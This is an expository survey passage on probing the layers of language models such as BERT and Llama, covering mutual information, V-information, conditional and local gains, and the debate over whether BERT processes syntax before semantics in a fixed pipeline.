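Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed that a probe should estimate mutual information, the standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(h; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | h)

Y is the label and h is the hidden state. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before seeing the hidden state. H(Y | h) is the uncertainty that remains after making perfect use of h.

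The data processing inequality, which also limited what Alain and Bengio could conclude from their image models, applies here. Layer 6 computes its output only from the token vectors of layer 5, so it cannot contain any information about the label that those vectors, taken together, lack. Mutual information may fall if a layer maps different inputs to the same output. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains that it stays the same if each input has a distinct output.

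Pimentel and colleagues assumed that no two sentences produce the same vectors. If so, every layer of BERT holds exactly as much information about the label as the sentence itself, and a curve that rises with depth cannot mean that the model has gained information about its input. They concluded that, by this definition, looking for syntax in a sentence's vectors is "nonsensical" because the answer is known in advance.

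Their assumption has since been proved for decoders. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) showed that different prompts give different last-token vectors with probability one, given random initial weights and ordinary training. Two prompts can share a vector only for exceptional settings of the weights, which neither random initialisation nor gradient descent reaches. Billions of comparisons in six language models found no shared vector.

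### Why one token's vector can gain information

The inequality applies to all the token vectors of a layer taken together. Most probes receive only a single token's vector, which can still gain information from other tokens through attention.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) reported such a gain in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. They trained transformers of the same design to predict the next word, to fill in missing words or to translate, then estimated how much each token's vector revealed about that token's identity. In the next-word model, this information declined with depth. In the model that filled in missing words, it declined and then recovered in the top two layers. Information lost from all of a layer's vectors together cannot reappear in later layers, so Voita and colleagues inferred that the vectors had obtained it from other tokens in the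 context.

Strictly speaking, though, one token's vector may gain little information about the label after the first layer. If the last token's vector is different for every prompt, it identifies the prompt and so contains all the information the prompt has about the label. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues requires only one attention head to carry information to the last token, so the result seems to hold from layer 1 onwards. The mutual information would then rise at layer 1 and stay constant. Voita and colleagues could still measure a decline and a recovery because they sorted the vectors into 10,000 clusters, which removed the fine differences between them.

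### Usable information

A vector can determine the prompt without making the prompt easy to work out. Nikolaou and colleagues reconstructed prompts exactly by trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduced the observed vector. Their method needs the vectors at every position, and they left efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise attributes the difficulty to the computation required, since only one answer is correct. A linear probe cannot perform this kind of search because it only multiplies and adds once.

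Pimentel and colleagues also showed how far real probes fall short of perfect ones. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, whose word vectors ignore context, on part-of-speech tagging in eleven languages. In theory, BERT's vectors cannot contain less information than fastText's, because each of them determines the word. Yet BERT did better in only five languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. They attributed this to the difficulty of training a probe on limited data, and called for a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract.

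Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had offered one a few months earlier. Their example is an encrypted message. In Shannon's theory it contains as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. To anyone else, the plain text is far more useful. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a set V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes:

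H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any probe f in V can reach

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here f[x](y) is the probability the probe gives the correct label y for input x, and H_V(Y) is the same lowest average for probes that receive no input. The difference is the V-information, or usable information. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. V-information is never negative because V must allow a probe to ignore its input, as a linear probe can by setting its weights to zero. An estimate from limited data can still be negative.

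Suppose a label is "yes" half the time. Without any input, the best probe gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 1 bit per example. If the best linear probe on layer 3 always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8, the loss falls to 0.32 bits, so layer 3 has 0.68 bits of usable information. If the best linear probe on layer 6 always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95, the loss is 0.07 bits and layer 6 has 0.93 bits of usable information. Layer 6 has more usable information than layer 3, though it may contain no more Shannon information.

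Both probes in this example are 100% accurate, so accuracy would not have shown the difference. Partly for this reason, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2024) chose V-information over accuracy in *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?* They probed LLaMA 2 models to see whether the hidden states distinguished true from false evidence in the prompt, and found that accuracy did not adequately capture the differences between layers.

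Xu and colleagues write that computation can create usable information, in violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) objects to the word "violation" because processing only makes existing information more usable and creates no new information. The disagreement is about wording, since on either account layers can make information more usable, much as decryption does.

Pimentel revised his position in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021), which defines a measure that depends on how much data the probe has learned from. Under this measure, processing can help. The measure approaches V-information as the data grow, under certain conditions. With very little data, a probe can overfit BERT's long vectors and do worse than it would with no vector at all. How much a layer seems to add can therefore depend on the size of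 the probe's training set as well as on the layer.

### Conditional probing

Subtracting the score of a baseline, usually layer 0, from a layer's score can understate what the layer adds, because the result also reflects any information the layer has lost. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give the example of a hidden state that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself does not determine it. Few words are ambiguous in this way, so a probe on that hidden state would score below a probe on the word alone, and the difference would be negative even though the hidden state holds exactly the information that the word lacks.

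Their solution is to give the baseline to both probes. One probe receives the baseline concatenated with the layer. The other receives the baseline and a row of zeros in place of the layer, and the difference between their scores is the layer's contribution. With layer 0 as the baseline, it estimates the conditional V-information:

I_V(hₗ → Y | h₀) = H_V(Y | h₀) − H_V(Y | h₀, hₗ)

The layer gets no credit for repeating what layer 0 already provides, and loses none for having dropped it.

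Hewitt and colleagues tried this with linear probes on ELMo and on RoBERTa-base, a twelve-layer model with BERT's design and longer training. In RoBERTa, the embeddings left about 0.34 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech. The table shows by how many bits each of four layers reduced that uncertainty, calculated from their results.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
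| Plain gain over layer 0 | 0.191 | 0.219 | 0.207 | 0.175 |
| Conditional gain over layer 0 | 0.194 | 0.226 | 0.227 | 0.219 |

The plain gain peaks at layer 4 and loses a fifth of its value by layer 12, while the conditional gain hardly falls. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the later layers keep what context reveals about the part of speech, and that only the information already available from the embeddings decays. The conditional gain peaks at layer 8, but the location of this peak is unreliable because the values for layers 3 to 11 lie within 0.003 bits of one another.

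Adding layer 0 improves accuracy slightly. It raises the share of words tagged correctly from 97.6% to 97.7% for a probe on layer 4, and from 96.9% to 97.5% for a probe on layer 12.

ELMo has two layers above its embeddings, and earlier work found more syntax in the lower one. For parts of speech, conditioning on the embeddings shrank the lower layer's lead from 0.04 bits to 0.02, so about half of that lead came from information already in the embeddings.

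Conditioning changed less on other tasks. For grammatical relations in RoBERTa, the drop from the best layer to the last shrank from 0.12 bits to 0.09. For named entities and sentence sentiment, the curves kept their shape. So the late layers seem to make some contextual information harder to extract on these tasks.

### Choosing the baseline

The baseline can also be simple features of the input. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) used such a baseline to re-examine Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on the moves of the board game Othello. A linear probe on one of its layers classified squares as black, white or empty with 74.5% accuracy. A probe given only a record of where players had placed discs, without accounting for later colour changes, reached 76.8%. Adding the hidden state to that record lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. But when the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the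 point of view of the player to move, adding the hidden state raised accuracy from 80.8% to 98.9%. The hidden state therefore encodes the board, but in a form that a linear probe for black and white cannot extract.

Garg also found that conditional gains are hard to compare across datasets. In one experiment, small transformers had to combine the results of several simulated studies, and probes predicted a statistic needed for the calculation. On a different kind of data, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 of the statistic's variance. The new inputs also revealed less about the statistic, and the largest gain a linear probe could have made from the full input fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The model's share of the possible gain was 95% on both datasets, although the drop in conditional gain alone would suggest a much worse representation.

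This is less of a problem when comparing layers on the same data against the same baseline, because the possible gain is then the same for every layer. But if the baseline changes from layer to layer, a layer that follows a good one has less room for improvement.

### Gain over the previous layer

Conditioning on layer 0 shows how much contextual information a layer holds, wherever in the model that information came from. In *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022) look for the layer where this information first appears. They compare the model to a traditional language-processing system made of separate programs, in which one would say that part-of-speech tagging happens in the tagger, even if later programs pass its tags along.

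They therefore replace the fixed baseline with the previous layer. With and without conditioning, this gives four measures, where Acc(l) is the accuracy of a probe on layer l and Acc(l, k) that of a probe on layers l and k together:

| Measure | Name in the paper | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gain over layer 0 | Global baselined probing | Acc(l) − Acc(0) |
| Conditional gain over layer 0 | Global conditional probing | Acc(l, 0) − Acc(0) |
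| Plain local gain | Local baselined probing | Acc(l) − Acc(l−1) |
| Conditional local gain | Local conditional probing | Acc(l, l−1) − Acc(l−1) |

A task with low scores at layer 0 leaves more room for gains than one with high scores. To compare tasks, Kunz and Kuhlmann convert the conditional local gain Cₗ of each layer into a share of all such gains, which they call emergent information (EMI):

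EMIₗ = max(0, Cₗ) / Σ max(0, Cₖ), summed over k = 1, 2, …, L

Negative gains count as zero, so the shares add up to one.

The table below uses the invented model from the section on cumulative probing to show how the measures differ. The first row repeats the model's single-layer accuracies, and the next two give new invented scores for pairs of layers. The remaining rows are calculated from the formulas.

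| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the layer alone (%) | 60 | 75 | 82 | 80 | 74 |
| Accuracy with layer 0 (%) | – | 77 | 84 | 84.5 | 80 |
| Accuracy with the previous layer (%) | – | 77 | 84 | 84 | 81 |
| Plain gain over layer 0 | – | 15 | 22 | 20 | 14 |
| Conditional gain over layer 0 | – | 17 | 24 | 24.5 | 20 |
| Plain local gain | – | 15 | 7 | −2 | −6 |
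| Conditional local gain | – | 17 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| EMI (%) | – | 59 | 31 | 7 | 3 |

The plain gain over layer 0 peaks at layer 2, while the conditional gain peaks at layer 3. Layer 3 has lost some of the information in the embeddings, and conditioning on layer 0 restores that information. Both local gains are largest at layer 1, which accounts for 59% of the total by EMI, even though a probe on layer 1 alone does seven points worse than one on layer 2.

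The conditional local gains add up to 29 points, three more than the differential scores, which compare each layer with all the earlier ones. A conditional local gain compares a layer only with the one before it, so if layer 3 loses information that was readable at layer 2 and layer 4 makes it readable again, the recovery counts as a gain for layer 4. Voita and colleagues' results with a masked-word model suggest that such recovery does happen.

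In a modern decoder, a linear probe that receives the hidden states from before and after a layer can recover the layer's update by subtraction, so the conditional local gain measures how much that update adds to the earlier state. In BERT, this is only approximately true because of normalisation.

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, which focuses on Qwen3, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) probed each layer's update by itself. They trained linear probes to recognise patterns such as ABBA in "cat dog dog cat", then tested them on sequences from a separate vocabulary, such as "oil pig pig oil". The probes transferred best on the updates of middle layers. This identifies layers that write the pattern into the residual stream, but it doesn't show whether the pattern was already there, because it doesn't use the earlier hidden state as a baseline.

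### Seven BERT models

Kunz and Kuhlmann applied their measures to seven twelve-layer BERT models, each trained on one language: Czech, English, Finnish, German, Hebrew, Swedish or Turkish. Their probe was a small neural network with 64 hidden units. They trained it on 1,000 sentences per language and averaged accuracy over ten runs with different random starting points.

They chose two pairs of tasks and expected one task in each pair to emerge deeper in the model than the other. The first pair was part-of-speech tagging, scored separately for words used with their most common tag and words used with a rarer one. Rarer tags should emerge deeper because recognising them takes more context, as when "run", usually a verb, is a noun in "a long run". The second pair was finding a word's grammatical parent, the word it depends on, and its grandparent, the parent's parent. In "the old dog slept",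 the parent of "old" is "dog" and the grandparent is "slept". Grandparents should emerge deeper than parents.

The table shows the layer at which each measure peaked, averaged over the seven models.

| | Common tags | Rarer tags | Parents | Grandparents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gain over layer 0 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| Conditional gain over layer 0 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Plain local gain | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
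| Conditional local gain | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Gains over layer 0 mostly peak in the middle of the model, while gains over the previous layer almost all peak in the first three layers. By EMI, those three layers supply on average about 76% of all gains for both kinds of tag, 67% for parents and 61% for grandparents. The middle layers therefore hold the most information but add little of it. Kunz and Kuhlmann suspect that these tasks rely mainly on surprisingly shallow features, since the biggest boost comes as soon as the model has any access to context.

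By the local measures, rarer tags gain most at layer 1 and common tags about a layer later, which reverses the expected order. This is plausibly because rarer tags depend on context, and layer 1 is the first layer to supply it. Common tags already score high at layer 0, so their later gains are small, and the layer with the largest gain could easily be a matter of chance. By EMI, layer 1 supplies 35% of the gains for rarer tags and 24% for common ones, but over the first three layers together the difference is less than one percentage point. For parents and grandparents, the peaks show no clear order, while EMI shows the expected order on average. Such reversals are relevant to the claim that BERT processes language in a fixed sequence of steps.

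The averages also hide large differences between models. Layer 1 supplied 55% of the gains for rarer tags in the Finnish model and 3% in the Turkish one. For grandparents, its share ranged from nothing in Hebrew to 39% in Swedish. Kunz and Kuhlmann never found the same order of tasks in all seven models, whether they counted the first one, two or three layers. They do not attribute this variation to the languages, because the models also differ in their training data and other details. They take it as a reason to question how far probing results generalise.

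Conditioning on the previous layer changed the shares by only about four to six percentage points on average, while the shares for paired tasks differed by 11 to 17. The slope of an ordinary single-layer curve therefore gives nearly the same result. This is consistent with the larger effect that Hewitt and colleagues found in RoBERTa's late layers, because a model can lose a good deal of word-level information over twelve layers while losing very little from one layer to the next.

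### What the local measures leave out

Kunz and Kuhlmann designed their measures expecting gains to come one after another. In a transformer, the residual stream can carry information past a layer, so the information may become hard for a probe to read at one layer and easy again at the next. If this happened often, the local gains would rise and fall from layer to layer and be less meaningful.

EMI also sets negative gains to zero, so it leaves out losses and can count noise as a contribution. Suppose a model gains 4 points in its first three layers and nothing in the other nine, but chance shifts each of those nine measurements up or down with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. EMI counts the upward shifts and drops the downward ones. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this adds about 0.12 points per layer on average, or 1.1 points in all, so about a fifth of the total measured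 gain is attributed to the nine layers that add nothing. For tasks with small gains, the true share of the first layers may therefore be higher than EMI indicates.

To measure losses, Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest applying the local measures in reverse order. With conditioning, the loss is what the previous layer adds to the current one, or Acc(l, l−1) − Acc(l). In the invented model, layer 3 loses 84 − 80 = 4 points and gains 2, for a plain local gain of −2. Layer 4 loses 7 and gains 1. A single-layer curve shows only the net change, but with separate figures for loss and gain, we can distinguish a layer that does nothing from one that replaces old information with new.

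Losses also occur in models other than BERT. In *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) tracked the change in V-information from layer to layer in Llama and other decoders, which is a plain local gain. Instead of training a probe, they applied the model's own output step to each layer's hidden state and measured how much probability it gave to the answer contained in the prompt. Usable information rose over a run of layers and then levelled off or fell. The Llama models generally had more of it in their intermediate layers than in the last one. In one example, the correct answer, "Google", was the top prediction at layer 26 but not at the last layer.

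## Do language models process grammar and meaning in a fixed order of layers?

Older language-processing software often worked as a pipeline in which one program tagged the parts of speech, the next worked out the grammatical structure, and later ones dealt with meaning. In 2019 two research groups reported that BERT's layers follow much the same sequence, and many researchers came to treat this as the standard description of the model. Later work supports the weaker claim that, on average, probes can read simple properties of words and short phrases at lower layers than relations that span more of the sentence. Nobody has found a clear boundary between layers for grammar and layers for meaning.

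### The evidence for a pipeline

Ganesh Jawahar, Benoît Sagot and Djamé Seddah (2019) used single-layer probes on BERT-base for ten sentence-level tasks. The table shows the highest-scoring layer for each task, as listed in Niu, Lu and Penn's 2022 re-analysis, *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*

| Group | What the probe predicts | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Length of the sentence | 3 |
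| Surface | Which word from a fixed list it contains | 4 |
| Syntactic | Depth of its grammatical tree | 6 |
| Syntactic | Sequence of its main phrases | 7 |
| Syntactic | Whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | 9 |
| Semantic | Tense of the main verb | 9 |
| Semantic | Whether the subject is singular or plural | 6 |
| Semantic | Whether the object is singular or plural | 7 |
| Semantic | Whether an odd word has replaced a noun or verb | 12 |
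| Semantic | Whether two joined clauses have swapped places | 9 |

Jawahar and colleagues concluded that BERT keeps surface information in its lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top.

Tenney and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with scalar mixes and cumulative probes, mainly on the 24-layer BERT-large. Five of their eight tasks were part-of-speech tagging, named entities, coreference, dependencies (grammatical relations between pairs of words) and constituents (the phrases that make up a sentence). The other three concerned meaning: semantic roles (who did what to whom), semantic proto-roles (finer properties of a participant, such as whether it acted on purpose) and relations between two things the sentence mentions, such as cause and effect.

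A task's expected layer is the average depth at which a cumulative probe improves on it. It was lowest for parts of speech, at about layer 3, and rose through constituents, dependencies and semantic roles to coreference, between layers 9 and 10. A traditional language-processing pipeline would use the same order. The mixing weights for syntactic tasks were mostly concentrated in a few layers, while those for semantic tasks were spread across much of the model.

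However, the mixing weights placed semantic role processing much deeper in BERT than the differential scores did. The two measures can differ by ten layers, so any claim that BERT processes semantic roles at a particular layer depends on the choice of measure.

The order Tenney and colleagues report is an average, and they don't claim that every sentence follows it. They give two examples from BERT-base in which the probes' predictions change with depth. One contains "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", where "smoked" means "beat". The early probes label "toronto" as a place. In later layers, after the semantic-role probes have identified Toronto as the thing being smoked, the entity probes switch to "organisation", which is correct for a sports team. In the other example, the early probes label "today" in "china today" as a date, and later ones label the whole phrase as a name.

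Tenney and colleagues interpret this as the model using higher-level information to revise a lower-level decision, which a strict pipeline could not do. That is plausible, but a separate probe was trained for each depth, so the change could also come partly from differences between probes. Two selected sentences also cannot show how often BERT makes such revisions.

De Vries and colleagues found roughly the same average order in Dutch and multilingual BERT, and suggested that it is a general feature of BERT-type models. But when they looked more closely at part-of-speech errors, the pattern was much less orderly.

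### Does the order hold up statistically?

In both 2019 studies, the order was judged largely by eye. Niu and colleagues tested it statistically, and for the ten sentence tasks they used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that compares the tasks two at a time.

Niu and colleagues found a moderate correlation across all ten tasks (τ = 0.596), but it fell to 0.269 without the two surface tasks. The surface tasks raised the correlation because both peak at lower layers than every other task in the table, which puts all sixteen pairs of a surface task and a deeper one in the expected order. Of the fifteen pairs of a syntactic and a semantic task, the semantic task peaks later in eight, earlier in three and at the same layer in four. When Niu and colleagues assigned each task to a different layer, choosing the assignment with the best combined accuracy, the correlation between depth and whether a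 task was syntactic or semantic fell to nearly zero (0.049).

Even these best layers are uncertain. For tense, the scores of layers 6 to 11 are all within about 0.3 percentage points of each other, so there is little basis for calling it a middle-layer or top-layer task.

The result also depends on which tasks count as semantic. A reviewer objected that the tasks on tense, subject number and object number are arguably grammatical, and Niu and colleagues agreed. If those three tasks move to the syntactic group, τ computed without the surface tasks rises from 0.27 to about 0.60. But that leaves only two semantic tasks, too few to establish an order. The ten tasks therefore support a distinction between surface information and both grammar and meaning, but they are a poor test of whether grammar comes before meaning.

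Niu and colleagues numbered Tenney and colleagues' eight tasks by their place in the pipeline and correlated that number with each measure of depth. The expected layer correlated strongly with pipeline order (r = 0.933), but the centre of gravity of the mixing weights correlated only weakly (r = 0.319, p = 0.44), and chance could easily produce a correlation that weak.

Much of the weakness in the correlation comes from two tasks, proto-roles and relations. Their weights are spread so evenly across the layers that their centres of gravity, 12.7 and 12.8, are close to 12, the value equal weights would give. Without these tasks, the correlation would be about 0.87. So whether the mixing weights support a pipeline depends heavily on two tasks that have no clear location in the model.

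### Why Niu and colleagues reject the expected layer

The expected layer has the same problem with tasks spread over many layers. If a probe gained equally from each of BERT-large's 24 layers, its expected layer would be 12.5. If a probe for another task gained only from layers 1 to 3, its expected layer would be about 2. Ranking the tasks by expected layer would place the first one later, even though the gains for both start at layer 1 and those for the first task just continue through more layers.

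Niu and colleagues argue that this happened. The three most semantic tasks in the study have no localised peak. Niu and colleagues measured how far each task's differential scores were from an even spread, and this distance followed the pipeline almost as closely as the expected layer did (r = −0.869). The differential scores of all eight tasks peaked within the first four layers, six of them at layer 1. Kunz and Kuhlmann later measured local gains in seven BERT models and also found that most of the improvement came in the first few layers.

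Niu and colleagues also object that averaging layer numbers is a statistical fallacy because the numbers are ordinal. They give the order of the layers, but the step from layer 2 to 3 may not be equivalent to the step from 20 to 21. This objection seems weaker to me, since a layer number does count how many rounds of processing a vector has been through. But some rounds may do more processing than others, and a few gains in late layers can change the average a lot.

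As an alternative to averaging, they ranked BERT-large's layers by differential score for each task and used Kendall's τ to check whether the largest gains came early. The coefficient was positive for every task, from 0.659 for parts of speech to 0.261 for relations. All eight tasks therefore tended to gain more in the early layers, but this tendency was weaker for the semantic tasks. The coefficients still followed the pipeline order fairly closely (r = −0.793).

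So the pattern persisted when the measure changed, but its explanation remains open. BERT would produce the same scores if it processed surface, syntactic and semantic information in parallel from the start, with the semantic processing spread more evenly over the layers. For this reason, Niu and colleagues call the pipeline claim inconclusive.

### Short distances before long ones

Another possible explanation is that semantic tasks tend to involve words that are further apart. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend tested this on BERT-base in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021). They repeated the cumulative probing with seven of the eight tasks, leaving out part-of-speech tagging, and got similar results. They then sorted the test examples by context length, the distance from the first to the last word that the probe has to label. This is the length of the name when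 the probe labels a name, and it covers both words and everything between them when the probe labels a grammatical relation.

Longer examples generally had higher expected layers in coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relation classification. A task can therefore seem to be handled in later layers because its test set contains many long-distance examples.

Differences in example length can make it misleading to compare the layers at which a model handles two tasks. When Slobodkin and colleagues compared examples of similar length, dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities in every length range. But if all the dependencies in the test set spanned nine or more words and all the named entities spanned three to five, dependencies would appear to come later, even though the model was the same.

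Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks for one model by choosing the mix of lengths separately for each task. This is under 4% of the 5,040 possible rankings, so the order is not arbitrary. Some tasks stay ahead of others whatever the mix. Some of the 196 rankings also come from extreme mixes that no ordinary dataset would contain.

They also made a more realistic comparison by giving both tasks the length distribution of one of them. For one pair of tasks, this changed the gap in expected layer by 1.24 layers, making it more than fifty times as large. For another, it reduced the gap by 86%. In some pairs, the order of the two tasks reversed. A study that compares the depth of two tasks should therefore report results for each range of lengths, or at least match the lengths, before it attributes the difference to grammar and meaning.

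### What varies between sentences and training runs

Niu and colleagues also built a probe, GridLoc, to show detail that a single score per layer hides. Earlier scalar-mix probes learned one set of layer weights for a whole task, but GridLoc calculates new weights for every sentence, first over the tokens within each layer and then over the layers. A small recurrent network processes the sentence to set the token weights. The probe uses the weights to combine the vectors and passes the result to a classifier. Niu and colleagues trained GridLoc on the same ten sentence tasks with 20 random seeds, which set the probe's starting weights, and recorded 30 rounds of training for each.

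The layer weights again separated only the surface tasks from the others. Across all the runs, τ with the pipeline was 0.503 for all ten tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks.

The layer weights also varied considerably from sentence to sentence. For the task of detecting swapped neighbouring words, the highest-weighted layer had a standard deviation of 2.16 layers across test sentences with one random seed and 0.78 with another. The first run had a cluster of sentences for which layer 12 had the highest weight, and the second had no such cluster. In one run on another task, the average weights took about fifteen rounds of training to settle. A layer's importance, as measured by a single probe, may therefore reflect chance in that probe's training.

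The token weights were much steadier. In nearly every sentence, the probe gave the most weight to the same token at every layer, usually one obviously related to the task. This was the verb or its ending for predicting tense, the conjunction between the clauses for detecting swapped clauses, and BERT's special marker token for sentence length. This helps in choosing which token to probe, but it is weak evidence about the order of processing, because a probe for tense could be expected to rely on the verb at whichever layer the tense became readable.

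Tree depth was the exception, as the most heavily weighted token changed with the layer. Prepositions received the most weight at layer 3.2 on average, verbs at 5.0 and nouns at 7.3. Niu and colleagues note that these are all parts of speech, which belong to the same stage of a traditional pipeline, yet BERT seems to make them useful at different layers. They say they do not know how this helps the probe work out tree depth.

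GridLoc's weights call for the same caution as other mixing weights. Niu and colleagues argue that they are less prone to overfitting than probe scores because training does not optimise them directly. But training still adjusts them, along with the probe's other parameters, to improve its predictions, so they can still fit chance patterns. Their variation between seeds is a good reason not to trust any single run, but it is weaker evidence that BERT itself handles different sentences at different layers.

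### How much of the pipeline claim survives

The claim that surface information sits in the lower layers is the best supported, since even the critics' own measurements agree with it. In BERT, part-of-speech tagging also needs fewer layers than coreference on average. Several measures show this difference, and it holds even if the expected layer is not accepted as a task's location.

The evidence does not support dividing BERT into a syntactic middle and a semantic top, because the tasks overlap too much, most of them gain something from the first layer, and their order changes with the choice of examples. BERT might instead need fewer layers when nearby words provide enough information. This would roughly place grammar before meaning on many datasets, because a word's part of speech usually depends on its neighbours, while a pronoun may refer to something two lines back.

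The work since then has mostly asked narrower questions, which are easier to answer than whether a model handles "syntax" before "semantics".

### How BERT assembles a sentence

In *Derivational Probing*, Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) studied only grammar, asking whether BERT works out small phrases before the structure that joins them. In "The concert caused a major stir", the links within small phrases connect "the" to "concert" and "a" and "major" to "stir". The links that join these phrases connect the main verb, "caused", to "concert" and "stir".

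Their method combines cumulative probing with a structural probe, which looks for grammar in the distances between vectors. For each depth it mixes the layers up to that point into one vector m per token, then learns a matrix B such that

‖Bmᵢ − Bmⱼ‖ ≈ number of links between words i and j in the grammatical tree

In the example, "concert" and "caused" should be at distance 1, and "the" and "stir" at distance 3. Joining the words by the shortest available distances then gives a predicted tree. For each kind of structure, Someya and colleagues measured the share of correct links at each layer and calculated an expected layer from the improvements between layers. They used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia and repeated the training with five random seeds.

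In both BERT-base and BERT-large, links to the main verb had the highest expected layer in every sentence type, so BERT seems to build phrases first and join them later. The caveats about the expected layer apply to this result too. Links to the main verb also tend to be longer than links inside a phrase, so the result could reflect distance as much as grammatical level.

Someya and colleagues then tested whether the layer at which structure appears affects the model's behaviour, using sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes". The model passed if it gave this version a higher probability than the one with "avoids". The main-verb structure tended to appear too early when BERT-base failed and too late when BERT-large failed. Someya and colleagues suggest that there is a best range of layers for joining the phrases. But BERT-base failed on only 16 of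 1,000 pairs and BERT-large on 17, and the two models show opposite patterns, so this idea needs testing on many more failures.

In GPT-2 small and medium, by contrast, the two kinds of structure had nearly the same expected layers, so they seemed to develop in parallel. Someya and colleagues connect BERT's order with its two-way attention. In a decoder, the vector for "concert" cannot contain anything about "caused", which comes later, so the probe has to recover the link from what the verb's vector contains about the subject. A decoder also builds up its analysis from token to token, but this method follows only the change from layer to layer. An order found in BERT is therefore weak evidence about decoders, the models people mostly use today.

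### Word identity and inflection in newer models

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) extended layer-wise probing to 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5. They probed for a word's lemma, the dictionary form that "walk" and "walked" share, and its inflection, a grammatical form such as the past tense that "walked" and "jumped" share. They tested English in 19 models, and Chinese, French, German, Russian and Turkish in a smaller set.

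The two properties behaved very differently:

| Linear probe | Lemma | Inflection |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the first layers | 80–100% | 90–100% |
| Change with depth | Falls in all models, by varying amounts | Very little |
| Largest drop among the English results | From 90% to 30%, in DeBERTa v3 Large | None of note |
| Turkish | Falls from 95% to 25% | 85–92% |
| Selectivity | Near zero | 0.4–0.6 in most languages |

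Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on a control task with arbitrary labels. A value near zero means that the probe could learn arbitrary labels for words about as well as their lemmas. This is expected, because predicting a lemma mostly means recognising a word and looking up its label among thousands. Inflection, by contrast, has regular patterns that carry over across words.

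The decline of lemmas fits a decoder's task. A decoder starts with the current token and must end with a prediction of the next one, so the current word's identity becomes less important along the way. Li and Subramani also probed the output of the attention heads, averaged within each layer. In the middle layers, lemmas were much harder to read from this output than from the residual stream, which still carried them from earlier layers.

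Their results don't clearly support their initial conclusion that lemma information becomes nonlinear with depth, meaning that it is still present but a linear probe can no longer extract it. In one comparison, the small neural network did better than the linear probe and declined less. But in their analysis across languages, the linear probe was ahead by 20 to 50 points, though the gap narrowed in later layers. The network may have been too small, since it had only 64 hidden units to distinguish thousands of lemmas.

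Neither lemmas nor inflection is a good test of whether grammar precedes meaning. Lemmas fit the pipeline idea that surface information is easiest to read near the input. Inflection does not mark a stage in the pipeline, since a probe can read it from every layer. The ending of a word often reveals its inflection, as in "walked", so a probe can be accurate in the first layers even if the model has not analyzed the sentence.

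In a later revision, *Echoes of BERT*, Li and Subramani added eight English tasks and reported that modern models still had syntax in early layers, meaning and entities in middle layers, and discourse in later layers. The July 2026 version returned to the original title and the two word-level properties, and its abstract contains no claim about a pipeline. In that version, Li and Subramani also report that inflection stabilizes early in training, while the representation of lemmas keeps changing.

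### Looking for the order without a probe

*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (Liu, Srinivasan and Penn, 2026) argues, without training any probe, that models process syntax in early layers and semantics in late ones. Gerald Penn had earlier criticized this pipeline view as a co-author of the 2022 re-analysis.

For each token in a text, Liu and colleagues measure how closely the other tokens' hidden-state vectors point in the same direction as its own, then check whether this predicts how long those vectors are. If it does, they call the token a magnet. A magnet is "attracting" if vectors that point more nearly in its direction are longer, and "repelling" if they are shorter. Its strength is R², the share of the variation in length that direction accounts for.

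Liu and colleagues applied this to 100 paragraphs in BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B. They gave the decoders each text twice and measured only the second copy, because a decoder processes each token without access to later ones. In the early layers, the repelling magnets were mostly punctuation and function words such as "the" and "was". The correlation between a token's magnet score and whether it was a content word reached 0.8, then declined with depth.

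Five quite different models give strikingly similar results, but this does not yet show that early layers process syntax. A model could separate "the" from "movie" without analysing a sentence, because whether a word is a function word depends largely on the word itself. The separation fades in later layers, but that does not show that meaning takes over.

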